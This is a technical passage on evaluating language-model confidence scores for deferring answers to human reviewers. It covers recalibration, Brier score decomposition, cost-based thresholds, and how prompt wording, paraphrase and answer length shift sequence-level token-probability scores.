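Brier examined 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecaster put the probability of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale, which is called recalibration. In the 1,000-answer example, recalibration changes 0.95 to 0.90, 0.80 to 0.70 and 0.60 to 0.30, which reduces the reliability term to 0.

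Temperature scaling could not make these changes, because the lowest group has to go from 0.60 to 0.30, and dividing the log odds by a positive constant never moves a score across 0.5. A more flexible recalibration method can make them, given enough answers with known outcomes.

Zhu and Ebert, of American and Australian weather centres, explain that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Resolution depends on the size and accuracy of each group of answers with the same score, not on the score itself. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores and merges none of them therefore leaves the groups, the resolution and the AUROC unchanged. After recalibration, the 70 wrong answers still have the same score as the 630 right ones, but that score is now 0.90 instead of 0.95.

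Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves more generally that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, a function of a forecast can have less resolution than the forecast itself but never more. For example, if a recalibration method gave the top two groups the same score, resolution would fall from 0.034 to 0.028.

This limit applies to functions of the single number. A developer who combines the separate token probabilities differently, or who samples more answers, uses information that the original score left out. That information may separate some of the 70 errors from the right answers, but the developer can only find out by testing on checked answers.

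### Reliability diagrams without fixed bins

Real sequence-level scores rarely repeat. If all 1,000 answers had different scores, each group of answers with the same score would contain only one answer and have an accuracy of 0 or 1. Murphy's resolution would then equal the uncertainty term however bad the scores were, and the reliability term would equal the whole Brier score. Evaluators avoid this by sorting scores into bins, but then the three terms usually don't add up to the Brier score of the original forecasts. Siegert explains that the terms describe a different set of forecasts, in which each bin's average score replaces the individual scores in it.

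The choice of bins can also change the conclusion. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three reliability diagrams looked drastically different. Their alternative, CORP, lets the data determine the bins. It assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises, and it uses an established procedure called the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

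1. Sort the answers by score, and give each right answer the value 1 and each wrong answer the value 0.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, pool the two and give both their average.
3. Repeat this, pooling whole groups where necessary, until the values never fall.

Suppose six answers have scores of 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.97, and their values are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The second value is higher than the third, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 0.5. That is still higher than the fourth value, so it averages all three to get ⅓. The recalibrated scores are 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1 and 1, and each run of equal scores is a bin. One or two answers are too few to establish an accuracy of 0% or 100%, so CORP diagrams also show how much the curve could vary by chance.

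With CORP, evaluators who have the same data get the same diagram because they don't have to choose a number of bins. The reliability and resolution terms are never negative, and the three terms combine to give exactly the Brier score. In the 1,000-answer example, accuracy rises with the score, so CORP gives the same terms as Murphy's formula.

In the Niamey rain forecasts, the European weather centre's ensemble, which runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting points, had a Brier score of 0.266, the worst of the four methods tested and worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the overall frequency of rain. But in the decomposition, its reliability term was 0.066, and its resolution of 0.044 was higher than that of two rivals. Recalibration would have cut its Brier score to 0.200, second best of the four if all were recalibrated. This figure is optimistic because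 it comes from recalibrating and grading on the same 86 forecasts.

CORP assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, which may not hold for language models. If a model is most confident when it repeats common misconceptions, accuracy falls at the top of the scale, and CORP hides the fall by pooling those answers with less confident ones into a flat stretch. CORP's uncertainty bands also assume that cases are independent, or at least interchangeable. A test set with ten paraphrases of every question contains much less independent evidence than one with the same number of unrelated questions.

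### The threshold that minimises cost

Suppose a review costs r and a wrong answer that the system acts on costs e, which is more than r. Right answers cost nothing, and the reviewer makes no mistakes. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected costs are:

- acting on it: (1 − p) × e
- deferring it: r

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × e < r, which rearranges to:

p > 1 − r/e

The best threshold for a calibrated score is therefore 1 minus the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 5, the threshold is 0.80, and the tolerable chance of error is 20%. (If the reviewer also makes mistakes, the threshold should be lower, because review then removes only part of the expected loss.)

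DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove this result for language models that either act or escalate. They also show that if every score is too high by the same amount, the expected loss rises with that amount. When scores are 0.10 too high, a threshold of 0.80 accepts answers with only a 0.70 chance of being right.

In the 1,000-answer example, the middle group has this problem. With an error costing 5, the possible policies cost:

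- reviewing everything: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000
- reviewing nothing: 200 errors × 5 = 1,000
- using the raw score: 100 reviews + 130 errors × 5 = 750
- using the recalibrated score: 300 reviews + 70 errors × 5 = 650

The raw score of the middle group just reaches the threshold, so the system acts on those 200 answers. After recalibration, it defers them. Reviewing them costs 200 but avoids 60 errors that would have cost 300.

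The error rate among accepted answers would not have revealed this mistake. With the raw score, the system accepts 900 answers and gets 14.4% of them wrong, which is below the tolerable 20%. But that average combines 700 answers with a 10% error rate and 200 with a 30% error rate. The threshold rule applies to each answer's chance of error, so an operator has to check the accuracy of answers just above the threshold as well as the average across all accepted answers.

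An operator could instead ask the model to weigh the costs and decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, telling them how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases. They estimated that the accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time ranged from 53% to more than 100%, which means that some models would escalate most cases however accurate the rule was. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error cost four times as much as escalation only raised its share of cost-optimal decisions from 62.0% to 63.9%. The share reached 78.8% when the model also reasoned at length. Software that compares a score with a threshold applies the cost rule exactly, so the main thing to verify is the quality of the score.

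### The cost-loss model and relative value

Meteorologists have used the same calculation, which they call the cost-loss model, since the early twentieth century. David Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a user who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L, for example by gritting a road before ice forms. If the forecasts are reliable, the user should take the precaution whenever the probability of the event is above C/L. For deferral, the event is a wrong answer, the precaution is a review, and C/L is r/e.

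Relative value is the share of the possible saving that a forecast delivers. The starting point is the cheaper of the two fixed policies, reviewing everything or reviewing nothing. The ideal is perfect knowledge, with which a person would review only the wrong answers:

relative value = (cost of best fixed policy − cost with score) / (cost of best fixed policy − cost with perfect knowledge)

A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than a fixed policy, and a negative value is worse than a fixed policy. In the example, the total cost with perfect knowledge would be 200, for 200 reviews. The raw score has a relative value of (1,000 − 750) / (1,000 − 200) = 0.31, and the recalibrated score has a relative value of 0.44.

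The same scores can be worth much more or less when the cost of an error changes. In this table a review still costs 1:

| Cost of an error | Threshold | Best fixed policy | Cost with raw score | Cost with recalibrated score | Relative value, raw | Relative value, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 400 | 400 | 360 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1,000 | 750 | 650 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1,000 | 860 | 860 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
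| 15 | 0.933 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1,000 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The recalibrated score is most valuable when an error costs 5, because r/e then equals the overall error rate of 20% and the two fixed policies cost the same. When an error costs 15, using the raw score costs more than reviewing everything. Its top group is at 0.95, above the threshold, so the system acts on 700 answers that are only 90% accurate.

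When an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the tolerable error rate is 2%. Even the top group's rate is 10%, so acting on one of its answers has an expected cost of 5 reviews. The best policy is to review everything, which leaves the score with no value. Recalibration can't help, because no group of answers is accurate enough. In this example, the recalibrated score saves money only when an error costs between about 1.4 and 10 reviews, limits set by the error rates of the lowest and highest groups (1/0.7 and 1/0.1).

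A badly chosen threshold can also make a good forecast useless. Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* considers forecasts of unusually warm weather for a user whose precaution costs a tenth of the possible loss. Acting whenever the probability was at least 10% brought 40% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have given, but waiting until it was above 50% brought none. By the same reasoning, the 90% threshold in Google's tutorial is best only if the score is calibrated and an error costs ten times as much as a review.

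These calculations measure a score's value on cases whose outcomes are already known. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR notes that the value on new cases may be lower if conditions change, if the sample used to choose the threshold was too small, or if the forecasts are unreliable.

Medical researchers use a similar method, decision curve analysis, to judge whether a prediction model should guide treatment. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compare it with the cost curves that computer scientists use. Decision curves plot a quantity called net benefit over a range of thresholds. If t is the tolerable chance of error, r/e, the version for deferral is:

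net benefit = (wrong answers reviewed / n) − t/(1 − t) × (right answers reviewed / n)

When an error costs 5, t is 0.2 and each unnecessary review counts a quarter as much as a caught error. The raw score has a net benefit of 0.070 − 0.25 × 0.030 = 0.0625, and the recalibrated score has 0.130 − 0.25 × 0.170 = 0.0875. Both fixed policies have a net benefit of 0. The recalibrated score's advantage of 0.025 over the raw score is equivalent to catching 25 more wrong answers per 1,000 with no extra unnecessary reviews.

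Millard and colleagues recommend adding a curve for the highest net benefit that recalibration alone could achieve. An operator can then see whether to recalibrate the score or find a better one. The curves are most helpful when people disagree about how harmful an error is, since a score that beats both fixed policies over the whole plausible range is useful whoever is right. Adding up net benefit over several thresholds is riskier because it relies on assumptions about how that harm changes from one threshold to another.

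### Why averages mislead when errors are expensive

Richardson gives an example in which two standard measures seem to disagree. Forecasts of heavy rain, which occurred about 2% of the time, had an AUROC-based skill score of 0.65 (an AUROC of about 0.83) but a Brier skill score of only 0.06. The Brier skill score measures improvement over always forecasting the overall frequency, and it equals the overall value to a group of users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The AUROC-based score is closer to the value for the user who benefits most. An operator with a particular cost-loss ratio needs the value at that ratio, which neither score provides.

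The few studies of real weather decisions that Richardson lists found low cost-loss ratios, such as 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If a deferral system had ratios in this range, the loss from an error would be 8 to 50 times the cost of a review. The best confidence threshold would then be between 0.875 and 0.98, so only the accuracy of the most confident answers would matter.

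To see how averages can hide that accuracy, compare the score in the running example with a second invented score for another set of 1,000 answers, of which 800 are again right. The second score puts 300 answers in its top group, with 3 wrong, and the other 700 in a single lower group, with 197 wrong. Both scores are recalibrated:

| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in top group | 10% | 1% |
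| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Brier score | 0.126 | 0.145 |
| Cost when an error costs 5 | 650 | 715 |
| Cost when an error costs 50 | 1,000 | 850 |

The first score has the better AUROC and Brier score, and it leads to a lower total loss when the loss per error is small. When each error carries a loss of 50, the first score does not reduce the total loss, while the second lets the system handle 300 answers alone and reduces the total loss by 15%. A score is fit for high-stakes use only if the error rate among its most confident answers is below the tolerable rate. ECE and AUROC average over all the answers, so neither can establish this. Measuring a very low error rate also requires checking many answers.

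Averages over different tasks can be just as misleading. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions, its estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low on loan approvals and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. An operator who relied on the average when moderating comments would let through many more errors than expected.

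### Five tests for the evidence

These principles give five tests for the experiments and working systems that follow:

- **Better than simple baselines.** Deferring by the score should leave fewer errors than deferring the same number of answers at random, or by something as cheap as answer length or question type.
- **Separation of errors.** Wrong answers should score lower than right ones, including within the range of scores that the system would accept.
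- **Calibration near the threshold.** If the operator reads the score as a probability, answers just above the threshold should be right about as often as the score implies.
- **Value at the stated costs.** For the actual costs of review and error, using the score should be cheaper than both reviewing everything and reviewing nothing.
- **Stability under irrelevant change.** Rewording a question or padding an answer should not move a case across the threshold if the answer is just as likely to be right as before. Verification on a single fixed set of prompts can't detect this problem, so it needs experiments that change one thing at a time.

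## Controlled experiments: how prompt wording and paraphrase change the score

Each token probability depends on all the text before it, so changing any of that text can change the score, even if the meaning and the answer stay the same. Rewording the instructions, the answer, or the question without changing the meaning should not affect whether a case goes to a person.

An instruction to reply in a few words should change the probabilities a model gives its replies, because it is meant to make long replies less likely. Two wordings of an answer are different strings, so even a perfect model of text would usually give them different probabilities. Two wordings of a question should lead to much the same answers, although the wording can contain hints, such as whether the person asking is a doctor. These effects are not faults in a model that predicts text, but they are a problem when the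 score is used to trigger deferral.

### The same answer after different instructions

Changing a prompt often changes the answer too, which makes it hard to tell why the score changed. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, avoided this problem by keeping the answers fixed. They put questions from four datasets to five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 734 to 1,155 questions for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The prompt asked for a short best guess and the probability that it was correct. They stored each guess with its stated probability and a label for whether it was correct. They then placed the same guess after other texts and recomputed its length-normalised likelihood.

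In the bare context, the prompt was the question followed by "Answer:". The answers had an average score of 0.149 in this context and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced them. AUROC was 0.568 in the bare context and 0.757 after the original prompt, and it was higher after the original prompt in all 20 combinations.

The change was large enough to reverse comparisons with veralised confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.702, better than the token score in the bare context but worse than the token score after the original prompt. On average, the change of context moved the AUROC gap between the two signals by 0.189, more than the average size of the gap in the bare context (0.145). For ECE, the gap moved by 0.287, compared with an average size of 0.304. Counting only statistically clear cases, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations on each measure. A study that finds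 one signal better than the other is therefore hard to interpret unless it reports the full prompt.

The token score's average ECE was almost the same in both contexts, 0.309 and 0.308, but the errors were in opposite directions. The average score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations in the bare context, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt.

To find the cause, Kim and Kang built up the original prompt in steps and scored the same answers after each version:

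| Prompt | Word before the answer | Average score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Question alone | "Guess:" | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | "Guess:" | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Original prompt without the request for a probability | "Guess:" | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Full original prompt | "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give only a short guess raised AUROC the most, by 0.109 in this sequence and by 0.173 when the researchers made the same edits but kept "Answer:" in place until the last step. This is likely because, without the instruction, full sentences and other openings take probability away from the bare answer. Asking for a probability raised the average score by 0.07 but left AUROC almost unchanged.

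Some of the rise in the score is a selection effect, because the model had chosen these answers for being probable after the original prompt. To check this, the researchers collected a second set of answers using only the short-guess instruction. The average score of these answers still rose from 0.157 in the bare context to 0.545 after the original prompt, and their AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.730. Their AUROC was highest, at 0.775, after the short-guess instruction. The check is only partly independent, since about 40% of the second answers were identical to the first.

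The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, and AUROC again rose in every combination. The effect was weaker and less consistent in base models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. But these models often did not follow the requested format, and only 12% of the questions were usable for one of them. When the models were given lettered options and answered with a letter, the ECE gap changed by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it changed by 0.343 on one dataset and 0.148 on the other. So decision-token probabilities are often more stable, but an operator has to check this for the model in use. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before they answer.

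### What this does to ranking and to a fixed threshold

Because AUROC measures ranking, a change in it means that some answers changed rank. Suppose a right answer scores 0.10 and a wrong one 0.20 in the bare context, but after the original prompt the right answer scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.70. No order-preserving adjustment, such as temperature scaling, can turn the first pair of scores into the second.

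The recalibration results are consistent with this. With a flexible order-preserving method fitted separately in each context, the Brier score was still 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 after the original prompt. Applying the recalibration fitted in one context to the other raised the score by 0.124 or 0.149, depending on the direction.

The averages alone are enough to show the effect on a fixed threshold of 0.50:

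- **Bare context.** No score is below 0, so if the average is 0.149, at most 30% of the answers can reach 0.50 (0.149 / 0.50).
- **Original prompt.** No score is above 1, so if the average is 0.732, at least 46% of the answers must reach 0.50 ((0.732 − 0.50) / 0.50).

The same threshold therefore defers at least 70% of the answers in one context and at most 54% of the same answers in the other. It is more dangerous to choose a threshold in the bare context and apply it after the original prompt. A threshold of 0.15 might look reasonable in the bare context, where it is close to the average score. But wrong answers averaged 0.658 after the original prompt, so at least 59% of them would reach 0.15 and the system would act on them.

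### Smaller changes to the instructions

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested smaller changes than going from a bare question to a detailed instruction. They kept each question fixed and used ten equivalent instructions, such as "Answer the question, give ONLY the answer" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question". They tested 11 models on four sets of short factual questions, and the models generated a new answer each time. When the answers to a question had the same meaning, their length-normalised likelihoods had an average standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06.

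This result is compatible with the much larger shift in the fixed-answer experiment because all ten instructions asked for a short answer. Switching from one short-guess prompt to another in the fixed-answer experiment also changed the AUROC gap by only 0.050.

The score for an individual question can still cross a threshold when the instruction changes. Qwen2.5-14B correctly named the anode as the electrode where oxidation occurs under all ten instructions, but its score ranged from 0.72 to 1.00. With a threshold of 0.90, the system would accept the answer under eight instructions and defer it under the other two. The average also leaves out every instruction that led to an answer with a different meaning from the first answer. These made up 12% of cases on the dataset with the most consistent answers and 36% on the dataset with the least consistent answers.

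A small standard deviation can also be misleading. Platt scaling, a recalibration method with two fitted constants, reduced the variation to about 0.01. But it squeezes all the scores closer together, which also shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers. If the operator converts the threshold in the same way, the same cases still go to a person. The share of cases that cross the threshold when the wording changes is a better measure of stability for deferral.

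Wording also matters when a prompt states how bad each kind of error is. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four models classify the diabetes risk of 768 patients as HIGH or LOW. The prompt used one of three wordings to state how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. The probability of HIGH should rise as the stated severity of missed cases increases, and fall as the stated severity of false alarms increases. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed the tests for this pattern. This is a further reason to account for the severity of errors in the threshold instead of the prompt.

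### A bound on the difference between equivalent prompts

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derived an approximate limit on how far the probability of the next token can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. Inside the model, each prompt becomes a list of numbers, called a hidden state. If h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states of the two prompts and t is the next token, then approximately:

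|log p(t | h₁) − log p(t | h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient of log p(t | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The first factor on the right measures how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state changes, and the second is the distance between the two hidden states. If their product is 0.5, a probability of 0.50 after one prompt could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.82 after the other. For an answer with several tokens, the limit on the change in the log of the geometric mean probability is the average of the tokens' limits.

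They calculated this limit for 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, making the limit too loose to guarantee that the two probabilities would be close. When they set the distance to 0 at a chosen layer, the outputs became less sensitive to the prompt, which suggests that the distance partly causes this sensitivity.

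A loose limit allows a large difference but doesn't show that one occurs. The formula is also a first-order approximation, accurate only when the hidden states are close together, and a distance of 70 may be too large for that. The template generally affected the model's raw output scores more than the question did, which is a more useful result for operators and fits the finding that the instruction causes most of the shift.

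### Rewording the answer

Xia and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed and sampled ten answers to each question. Asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama-3.3-70B gave these answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Concave" | Yes | 0.82 |
| "Concave lens" | Yes | 0.59 |
| "Convex" | No | 0.59 |

A threshold of 0.70 would accept "Concave" but defer "Concave lens", which is the same answer with one more word. No threshold could separate "Concave lens" from the wrong answer.

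Most differences were smaller. Across the four datasets, the scores of equivalent answers to a question had an average standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.08. The researchers also measured how much more the score differed between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones. This extra difference averaged 0.200 when one answer was right and the other wrong, and 0.183 when both were right or both wrong. A change of meaning therefore shifted the score almost as much when it didn't affect correctness as when it did. P(True) separated the two cases much more clearly, with averages of 0.347 and 0.231.

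The problem is greater when a model scores an answer it did not generate. In the experiment by Kim and Kang, the model's correct answers had an average score of 0.833 when scored after the prompt that produced them. The dataset's reference answers to the same questions averaged only 0.460, even though some were the same string as the model's answer. A team that sets a threshold using a model's own answers, then applies it to answers written by people or other software, will defer many correct ones.

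Verbalised confidence also depends on the wording of a supplied answer. On TriviaQA, the models' stated probability averaged 0.114 higher for the reference form of a correct answer than for the first alternative form in the dataset.

Scoring each answer by its most probable wording doesn't solve the problem, because it raises the scores of wrong answers as well as right ones. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a method that paraphrases every option in a multiple-choice question and keeps the highest log-likelihood for each. With a one-billion-parameter model on the science test ARC Easy, the method raised the log-likelihood of right options by an average of 1.50 and of wrong options by 1.79, and accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points. On a Spanish version of a harder test, right options gained slightly more than wrong ones, and accuracy rose by 4.0 points. Because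 a gain of 1.5 multiplies a probability by about 4.5, a system with a fixed threshold would accept many more answers without becoming much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Rewording the question

Much of the research on reworded questions measures accuracy instead of confidence. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on questions that another model had rewritten. Replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by an average of 7.72 percentage points. Changing the sentence structure reduced it by 1.64 points.

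Some of the larger drop probably occurred because the synonyms damaged the questions. In one example, the correct option was the established name of Maslow's theory, "Hierarchy of needs", and the synonyms turned it into "Ladder of necessities". The effect on deferral depends on how the score changes, which the study did not measure. If the score falls along with accuracy, more cases go to a person, as they should, but if it stays the same, the system acts on more wrong answers.

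Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the probabilities that models gave to each option in six-option questions. They set a threshold using the original wording of the questions, so that the options above it would include the right answer about 90% of the time. They then applied this threshold to reworded questions. With Qwen3-8B, the share of questions for which the options above the threshold included the right answer changed by less than two percentage points on each of five datasets. On MMLU, this share fell from 89.0% to 86.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 90.0% to 87.2% for Phi-3-small.

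Individual cases changed more than these averages show. Rewording a question added or removed 0.36 options per list on average. If a system acts only when exactly one option passes the threshold, adding or removing one option can decide whether a person sees the case.

Other confidence signals give mixed results. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared two wordings of each of 1,500 factual prompts. P(True) and verbalised confidence barely changed, but only because they were almost always close to certainty, whether the answer was right or wrong. Semantic confidence, estimated from 16 samples per prompt, changed by 0.163 on average. Chance could account for much of this change. If the most common answer had a true share of 0.7 under both wordings, its share in two sets of 16 samples would still differ by about 0.13 on average.

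*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary paraphrases had little effect on its calibrated probabilities, but that changing the order of the evidence did affect them. Two clinicians who list the same symptoms in different orders could therefore get different scores.

The least studied case is the sequence-level score of a free-form answer when only the question's wording changes. The two experiments that measured this score directly kept the question fixed, and the tests that reworded the question used option probabilities or other signals instead.

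### Averaging over rewordings

One proposed remedy is to ask the same question in several ways and combine the results. *SPUQ* (2024), an early version of this method, gives the example of asking a model whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. The model wrongly answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%, but its answers became unstable when the researchers paraphrased the question. In such cases, disagreement between wordings provides a useful warning, which the score for a single wording doesn't.

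Simple averaging can also make matters worse. Xin and colleagues averaged the raw option probabilities over six wordings and compared several alternatives on reworded questions, with thresholds set on the original wording:

| Method | Options added or removed by rewording | Lists containing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities, one wording | 0.36 | 91.4% |
| Raw probabilities, average of six | 0.58 | 86.1% |
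| Trained classifier, one wording | 0.20 | 90.0% |
| Trained classifier, average of six | 0.17 | 89.8% |

The classifier is a small network that predicts the right option from the model's hidden states. It accounted for most of the improvement, and averaging helped only when combined with the classifier. Training the classifier requires questions with known answers and access to the model's hidden states, which commercial services rarely provide.

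Averaging over six wordings also requires running the model six times instead of once, writing the paraphrases, and checking that they keep the meaning. An operator could reduce this work by rewording only the cases that score close to the threshold, but this would miss confident errors like the one about Jay-Z.

### When the operator fixes the prompt

A deployed system that uses one prompt largely avoids the variation caused by changing the instructions. Kim and Kang recommend computing the score with the same prompt that produces the answer and setting the threshold on that score, which also gave better ranking than using the bare context. This works as long as the whole prompt stays the same, including any hidden system text and the template that marks where the user's message ends. Adding a request for a probability moved the average score by 0.07, so even a small edit is reason to recheck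 the threshold.

Even when the prompt is fixed, patients describe the same symptom in different words, and people reporting a post to a moderator include different details in a different order. If the operator sets the threshold on a large sample of real messages, the sample already includes this variety, and the average error rate may turn out as expected. Tidy benchmark questions don't include it, so a threshold set on them may produce a different error rate on real messages.

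Even with a good sample, wording can affect which cases go to a person. Two people with the same problem may be treated differently because one phrased it in a way that raised the score. An operator can measure this by asking several people to reword a sample of real cases, running every version through the fixed prompt, and counting how many cases cross the threshold when the correct decision has not changed.

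## Controlled experiments: how answer length changes the score

Even when an operator keeps the prompt fixed, answers vary in length because one customer's question may need only a date while another's needs three paragraphs. The common formulas for combining token probabilities treat long and short answers differently, which can determine whether a person sees a case.

### The product, the average and the lowest token

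If a model gives every token a probability of 0.98, the sequence probability is 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82 for a 10-token answer and 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13 for a 100-token answer. With a threshold of 0.50, the system would defer every such answer of 35 tokens or more.

Length normalisation, which gives each token's probability an exponent of 1/L in an answer of L tokens, brings both answers to 0.98. But averaging has the opposite fault. Suppose the decisive token in an answer, such as the number in a drug dose, has a probability of 0.10, and every other token has 0.99. A short answer shows the doubt clearly, while a long one hides it among easy words:

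| Answer | Product | Geometric mean | Lowest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, all at 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 tokens, all at 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 tokens, one at 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 100 tokens, one at 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

A hundred-token answer in which every token had a probability of 0.96 would have a geometric mean of 0.96. A system that used the geometric mean would therefore defer this answer, whose wording was only slightly uncertain, before it deferred one whose dose had a probability of 0.1.

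The lowest token probability flags the doubtful dose in an answer of any length. But a longer answer is more likely to contain a harmless token with a low probability, such as a word with several good synonyms. If 1% of harmless tokens fall below 0.50, independently of each other, then about 10% of ten-token answers and 63% of hundred-token answers contain at least one such token. A quantile, such as the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, is less sensitive to a single low-probability token. It therefore misses the dose in a hundred-token answer, because roughly the nine lowest probabilities don't affect it.

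Developers have not settled on one formula. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) proposes an uncertainty measure for passing unreliable cases to experts or larger models. The measure uses the raw product of token probabilities by default, with length-normalised variants for long outputs.

### Weighting tokens by their contribution to meaning

If the trouble with averaging is that every token counts equally, a natural repair is to give the decisive ones more weight. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, replace the exponent 1/L with a separate weight for each token:

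MARS score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × p_L^w_L, where w = 1/(2L) + u/2

Here u is the token's importance, between 0 and 1, and the importances in an answer add up to 1. Half of the total weight is spread evenly, as in length normalisation, and the other half follows meaning. To find the importances, the researchers used a small model that judges whether an answer to a question matches a reference answer:

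1. Split the answer into phrases, so that "William Shakespeare" stays together.
2. Remove one phrase and ask the small model whether the shortened answer still matches the original.
3. Give the phrase a high importance if the match fails, and repeat for every phrase.
4. Rescale the importances to add up to 1, and divide each phrase's share equally among its tokens.

They then trained a single 110-million-parameter network to do all of this in one pass. The network adds about 1.5% to the computation and memory of a seven-billion-parameter model.

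If this procedure gave all the importance to the doubtful dose, the five-token answer above would score 0.25 and the hundred-token answer 0.31, instead of 0.63 and 0.97. Those scores are close to ideal, but the procedure has to find the right token to produce them. The rescaling step also greatly magnifies small differences. If removing one phrase gives a raw importance of 0.90 and removing another gives 0.80, the first gets about 22,000 times the weight of the second. In an answer that names both a drug and a dose, the drug could therefore get nearly all the weight.

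Bakman and colleagues tested MARS on three sets of general-knowledge questions with five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. MARS had a higher AUROC than length-normalised likelihood in all 15 combinations of model and question set, by 0.028 on average and by 0.058 at most. The gain averaged about 0.05 on TriviaQA but only 0.013 on WebQA. Every baseline used length normalisation, so these results do not show whether MARS ranks errors better than the plain product of token probabilities.

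In a further test relevant to the lowest-token idea, the researchers gave each phrase's whole importance to its least probable token, and AUROC on TriviaQA hardly changed (0.751 against 0.751 for one model, and 0.777 against 0.780 for another). When they gave it to the most probable token instead, the benefit disappeared. Their explanation is that once a model has written "Shake", the token "-speare" is almost certain, so its probability doesn't indicate whether Shakespeare is the right author.

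The gain nearly vanished on 415 medical questions, where AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.629, which could be chance. Bakman and colleagues suggest that medical answers are harder to score because they often run to several sentences. If so, the correction helped least on long answers, where dilution is worst.

### Removing the trend with length

Another approach leaves the formula alone and corrects its output. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fit a straight line that predicts a score from the answer's length, then subtract the prediction. If u is the uncertainty of an answer, for example the negative logarithm of its sequence probability, then:

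corrected uncertainty = u − (α × length + β)

The constants α and β come from a sample of the model's own answers, which don't need to be marked. Suppose α is 0.03 and β is 0.20. A ten-token answer with a sequence probability of 0.50 has an uncertainty of 0.69, and the line predicts 0.50, so the corrected value is +0.19. A hundred-token answer with a sequence probability of 0.10 has an uncertainty of 2.30, but the line predicts 3.20, so the corrected value is −0.90. The long answer now counts as more reliable than the short one because its probability is high for its length.

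This correction is right only if accuracy does not depend on length. Where it does, the researchers use graded answers to fit another line that predicts quality from length, and subtract the predicted quality too. Answers whose length usually goes with poor quality then keep a higher uncertainty.

They measured the trends with open base models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on translation, one-sentence news summaries and the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

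| Task | Quality as answers get longer | Sequence probability | Length-normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Mostly little change | Falls | Rises slightly |
| News summaries | Rises slightly | Falls slightly | Rises |
| Mathematics | Falls | Falls | Rises slightly |

Length normalisation had not removed the effect of length in any of the three tasks. It had reversed it.

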